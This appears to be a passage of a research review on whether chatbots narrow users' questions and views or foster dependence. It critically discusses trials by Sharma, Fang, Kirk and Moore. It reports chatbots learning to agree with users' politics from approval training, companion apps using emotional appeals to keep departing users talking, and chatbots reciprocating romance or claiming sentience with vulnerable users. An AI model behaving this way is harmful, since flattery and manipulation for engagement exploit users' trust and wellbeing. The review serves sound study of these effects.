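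In a sample of about 26,000 open-ended requests to chatbots, Jiang and colleagues found that 24 per cent sought an explanation of a concept and a similar share concerned learning a skill. These figures don't show how many of the subjects were new to the person asking. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the variety of value-related concepts among GPT-3.5 users may have grown because people made better use of what a chatbot can do. The Washington Post experiment also suggests that AI answers can widen the range of what people are shown.

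However, this kind of variety depends heavily on what people ask. A recommender can suggest choral music to someone who has never thought about it, whereas a chatbot usually responds to the subject the user raises. Someone who asks only for reassurance may get nothing else. A company could have its chatbot occasionally suggest something unfamiliar or offer an opposing opinion, but if users gave those replies fewer thumbs-up, training on the ratings would make them rarer.

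## How chatbot users' behaviour changes

Researchers have to study real users to learn whether a chatbot widens or narrows what people ask and think about. The most direct evidence comes from short experiments in which people looked up political questions. Longer studies mostly measure how attached people become to a chatbot, and people can become attached without narrowing what they ask or think about.

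### One-sided questions

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether people ask more one-sided questions of a chatbot than of a search engine. They gave each of 115 Americans a contested topic, such as universal health care or student debt, and asked them to look for information and write a short essay. Each participant got one of three systems at random: an ordinary search engine, a chatbot based on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with links to its sources. For each topic, all three systems drew on the same 47 documents, with similar numbers for and against. The study took each person about 20 minutes.

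The researchers then sorted the questions by whether they favoured the participant's side. For each person, they subtracted the percentage of opposing questions from the percentage of agreeing ones. Someone who asked three agreeing questions and two opposing ones would score 20 per cent. The researchers scored the sentences in the essays the same way.

| Average per group | Search engine | Chatbot | Chatbot with sources |
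|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of questions towards own side | 1.5% | 15.0% | 16.2% |
| Lean of essay towards own side | 35.4% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| Shift of opinion towards own side (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Extra agreement with an article on own side (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.79 | 1.89 |

Chatbot users' questions were clearly more one-sided than search engine users', but they asked only three or four each, so the lean amounts to about half a question per person. Their essays were no more one-sided, and their opinions did not shift more. The last row shows how people responded to two new articles that everybody read at the end, one on each side. Chatbot users favoured the article on their own side more strongly, which Sharma and colleagues count as a form of polarisation.

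People can favour their own side when they choose what to read, as well as when they ask questions. Search engine users in this experiment opened an average of 4.5 articles on their own side and 3.3 on the other, so about 58 per cent of those clicks went to their own side. Chatbot users spent 117 seconds on answers that agreed with them and 79 seconds on answers that didn't, so 60 per cent of that time went to their own side. Clicks and seconds are not directly comparable, but some search engine users may have been selective when they chose which results to open instead of when they wrote their questions. If so, the difference in questions overstates how much the chatbot narrowed what people read.

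In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 new participants a chatbot that supported some participants' existing opinions and opposed others', both in how it wrote and in which documents it used. Participants' questions leaned towards their own side by 43 per cent with the supportive chatbot and 12 per cent with the opposing one, and their essays leaned by 52 and 16 per cent. Opinions did not differ significantly between these two groups.

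With a neutral chatbot, the lean of questions was 16 per cent. However, that group came from the first experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the neutral chatbot or the other two. The comparison between the supportive and opposing chatbots is therefore more reliable.

The second experiment shows a feedback loop inside a single conversation. People asked more one-sided questions when the chatbot agreed with them, and it then answered from the same side. In some cases they may only have been accepting the chatbot's offer, as when one participant wrote, "Yeah, give me that information please." But the effect on what people read would be much the same.

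The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on approval learned to agree with simulated users' political opinions. If a chatbot in public use learned to do the same, its users might ask less about opposing views. It is unclear from the ratings that Sharma and colleagues collected whether training on approval would teach a chatbot to agree with its users. Participants gave more thumbs-up to agreeing answers than to opposing ones (0.29 against 0.21 per person), but also more thumbs-down (0.08 against 0.04), so they may just have seen more agreeing answers.

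The Washington Post experiment, in which AI answers showed readers more topics, is consistent with this, because an answer can cover several topics and still respond to a one-sided question.

### Writing with a model

A model that helps people write may also affect their opinions. Sharma and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which a writing assistant was designed to favour one opinion on the topic. People who used it expressed that opinion more in their texts, and their own views moved towards it.

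If many people used the same assistant, their writing could become more alike. Chatbots also tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests, so people who copy those answers would produce similar texts, though people can reject or rewrite a suggestion. Sharma and colleagues measured how one-sided each essay was but did not compare different people's essays, so their results are not evidence for or against homogenisation.

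Even if texts written with a chatbot are more alike, the writers may return to their own ideas as soon as they work alone. To test this, researchers would have to take the chatbot away and compare what people write next with the work of people who never had it. Jakesch and colleagues found a shift in writers' opinions, which suggests that some influence can outlast the writing, but they gave the questionnaire straight after the task, so their study can't show whether the influence lasts for weeks.

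### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as trying to cut down and failing.

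The trial randomly assigned participants to use a text chatbot, one with a neutral voice, or one with an engaging voice instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". It also randomly assigned them a personal question to discuss each day, a non-personal one, or a free choice of subject. The engaging voice differed from the neutral one in its instructions, so the trial did not test the effect of training a chatbot on engagement.

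People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 4.4 with text. The researchers assigned these versions at random, so the version probably caused the difference. However, speaking may take longer than typing, so the 11 per cent difference between the two voices is a better estimate of the effect of a more engaging personality. People who chose their own subject spent 6.0 minutes a day, compared with 5.1 with personal questions and 4.9 with non-personal ones.

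The trial's best-known findings about heavy users are correlations. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. An increase of one standard deviation in daily use was associated with a rise of about 0.11 points in dependence on a five-point scale and 0.03 points in loneliness on a four-point scale. The researchers did not assign anyone to be a heavy user, so something else could explain these correlations. For example, someone who went through a break-up in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

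The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

Voice's effect on dependence is harder to interpret than its effect on time. Fang and colleagues report that people with either voice became less dependent than people who typed, but only after adjusting for time spent using the chatbot. That adjustment can mislead because the voice itself increased use. Suppose only the keenest users type for six minutes a day, while ordinary users talk to the engaging voice for that long. Looking only at people who spent six minutes then compares keen typists with ordinary talkers, which makes the voice look healthier than it is.

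The result also varies with the statistical model. In the main analysis, dependence was 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice than with text. In another analysis, which accounts for each person answering the same questions several times, the difference was 0.05 points and not significant. It was significant again in an exploratory analysis that included more background information on each person. Fang and colleagues also first measured dependence after a week of use, so the analysis leaves out most of what happened in that week.

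Only 39 per cent of participants finished the trial, which recruited 2,539 people according to a companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). If people who disliked one version were more likely to leave, the groups that remained would no longer be fully comparable.

Phang and colleagues also examined how people used ChatGPT outside the trial. They ran automatic classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users to detect emotional signs, such as pet names or requests for support. Most of these users showed such signs rarely or never, but some signs appeared in more than half of the conversations of a small minority. Most users' behaviour changed little over time. A few had emotional conversations more often and others less often, but the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or events in users' lives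 caused these changes.

### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial that varied the chatbot's personality more precisely. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained a steering vector, a set of numbers they could add to the model's internal calculations to make it seek a relationship with the user. Subtracting the same numbers made the model cold and formal.

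This gave the researchers five versions of one chatbot. The warmest version joked, described feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own. The researchers randomly assigned which version people used, whether they discussed emotional or political subjects, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

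| Outcome | Difference with a relationship-seeking chatbot |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was, first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| How helpful it was, whole month | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points higher |
| Feeling understood | 10.3 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |

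At the start, people liked the warm chatbot most. They then grew a little tired of it and came to like the formal one more, so most of the warm chatbot's advantage had gone by the end. This resembles the boredom in Knight's model of recommended music, and it is a problem for any company that trains a chatbot on first impressions. Meta's annotators, for example, compare single replies rather than using a character for a month.

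Kirk and colleagues argue that people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Participants' sadness when conversations ended did rise during the month, and it rose faster with the warmer versions. But most of the increase came in the last week, when they knew they were about to lose the chatbot. The trial also required them to keep talking to the chatbot, so it does not show whether they would have done so by choice.

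The researchers also looked for this pattern in individuals, and found that 23 per cent of participants grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would have shown the same combination if both ratings had moved up or down at random. Comparing the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot, about one more showed the pattern than if they had been given a relationship-avoiding one.

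Attachment and the wish for future companionship peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that a typical 2025 model was a little less warm than this peak. A company that tuned its chatbot for engagement might therefore settle on moderate warmth without anyone planning it.

After a month of conversations, the researchers detected no difference in mental health or social lives between people who used warm chatbots and those who used cold ones. People who discussed emotional subjects ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

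Of the measures in these studies, the wish for AI companionship comes closest to measuring taste. Kirk and colleagues asked about it before and after the month and assigned the chatbots at random, so the warmer versions probably caused the increase. Discussing emotional subjects had a slightly larger effect, of 7.5 points. However, a questionnaire answer doesn't show what people would choose if the alternatives were equally available. The researchers also asked the question at the end of the month, when the last conversation was still fresh.

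In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation with one of the chatbots. A month later, the warmer versions had no significant effect on their wish for AI companionship. The two groups waited for different lengths of time before this was measured, so comparing them doesn't establish that only repeated use changes what people want. One conversation may have had an effect that faded within the month, and the effect of twenty conversations might also fade in that time.

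### Which messages keep people talking

Trials like these exclude or protect vulnerable people as far as possible, so they reveal little about the most extreme cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families linked to a chatbot. Many had come to believe that the chatbot was conscious or that they had made a great scientific discovery with its help. Where the researchers could identify the model used in a chat, it was usually GPT-4o.

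Participants volunteered through a survey or a support group, and journalists referred some of them. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The sample can therefore help describe what happens in such cases, but it cannot show how common they are or whether the same messages have the same effect on other users.

A language model labelled each message, for example as expressing romantic interest or claiming that the chatbot was sentient. Its labels agreed moderately well with those of human readers. Moore and colleagues calculated how much longer a conversation continued after each kind of message. The rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average after a romantic message from either side as after other messages. It was more than 50 per cent longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient.

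This doesn't show that romantic messages kept people talking. Someone already attached to a chatbot will probably both write romantic messages and stay longer. The calculation also takes account of how far through the conversation each message came, which makes it hard to tell cause from effect. For example, a conversation of 100 messages has 50 left at its halfway point, while one of 20 has 10. If only the longer conversation turns romantic, romantic messages will seem to predict five times as many further messages, even if the romance had no effect on the length. Long conversations also have more time to become romantic.

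After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. This is consistent with each side encouraging the other, though a chatbot might also have been following role-play instructions. To test whether such replies prolong conversations, researchers would have to vary them at random, which would be hard to justify with people at risk of delusions.

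*Emotional manipulation by AI companions* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025, cited by Moore and colleagues) found that some companion apps use emotional appeals to keep users who try to end a conversation. A chatbot could learn this from a reward like Chai's, which favoured replies that users answered. The behaviour could also come from a developer's instructions or from imitating human conversations, so one can't tell from it alone how a company trained its model.

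Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts from 14 forums. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that the writers called themselves addicted to a chatbot or worried that they might be, and that the researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction. CTV News' *AI chatbot addiction a rising worry among researchers* reports that the most common symptom was salience, meaning that the chatbot dominated a person's thoughts and behaviour. Withdrawal was also common.

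These posts are evidence that some people experience their chatbot use as an addiction, though a post is not a diagnosis. They cannot show how many people do, because the researchers selected people who had already described themselves this way. The university's announcement suggests that chatbot design may be partly to blame, but without a comparison group the researchers can't separate the effect of design from that of the loneliness or boredom that led people to use a chatbot.

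### Dependence and narrowing

A user can become dependent on a chatbot without narrowing the range of subjects they discuss with it. Suppose Ben talks to a chatbot for 20 minutes a day about ten subjects. A year later he talks to it for two hours a day and feels anxious without it, but he still divides his time evenly between ten subjects. Use can also be narrow without dependence. Suppose Ana uses a chatbot for five minutes a week, asks only about sourdough, and would hardly notice if the chatbot disappeared.

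Most of the longer studies measure changes like Ben's. They do not test for narrowing in the sense that researchers use for recommenders.

Dependence could still narrow a person's life outside the chatbot. If Ben used to spend five hours a week each on friends, football, reading and the chatbot, the effective number of his leisure activities was 4. If he now spends 14 hours with the chatbot and two on each of the others, the number is about 2.6, however varied his conversations are. The Reddit posts about salience may describe this kind of narrowing, but the trials only weakly support it. Heavy users in the ChatGPT trial saw less of other people, but that was a correlation, and in the British trial a warmer chatbot had no detectable effect on people's social lives.

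Of these studies, the experiments by Sharma and colleagues come closest to addressing the worry about recommenders, because they measured which side of a question people asked about. People asked narrower questions within one sitting, but nobody knows whether the effect would grow over a year. The British trial provides some evidence that chatbots can change what people say they want, but the change was a new or stronger interest, which broadens a person's tastes unless it displaces other interests.

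The trials could not have detected much narrowing, because they controlled what most participants talked about. Kirk and colleagues assigned every participant to emotional or political subjects. Fang and colleagues let a third of their participants choose freely, and sorted all the conversations into 15 categories. People with the engaging voice made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions than the others. But that trial's published results are averages over the four weeks, so they do not show whether anybody's range of subjects shrank.

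No published experiment appears to have randomly given people either a chatbot trained for engagement or one trained for something else and then tracked the variety of what they ask, read or do. Chai and Meta have made this kind of random assignment in tests of their social chatbots. Both published figures on how much people used the chatbots, but neither reported how varied the conversations were. They could measure this by sorting messages by subject and comparing the groups month by month, using the same number of messages from each user to correct for how much people write.
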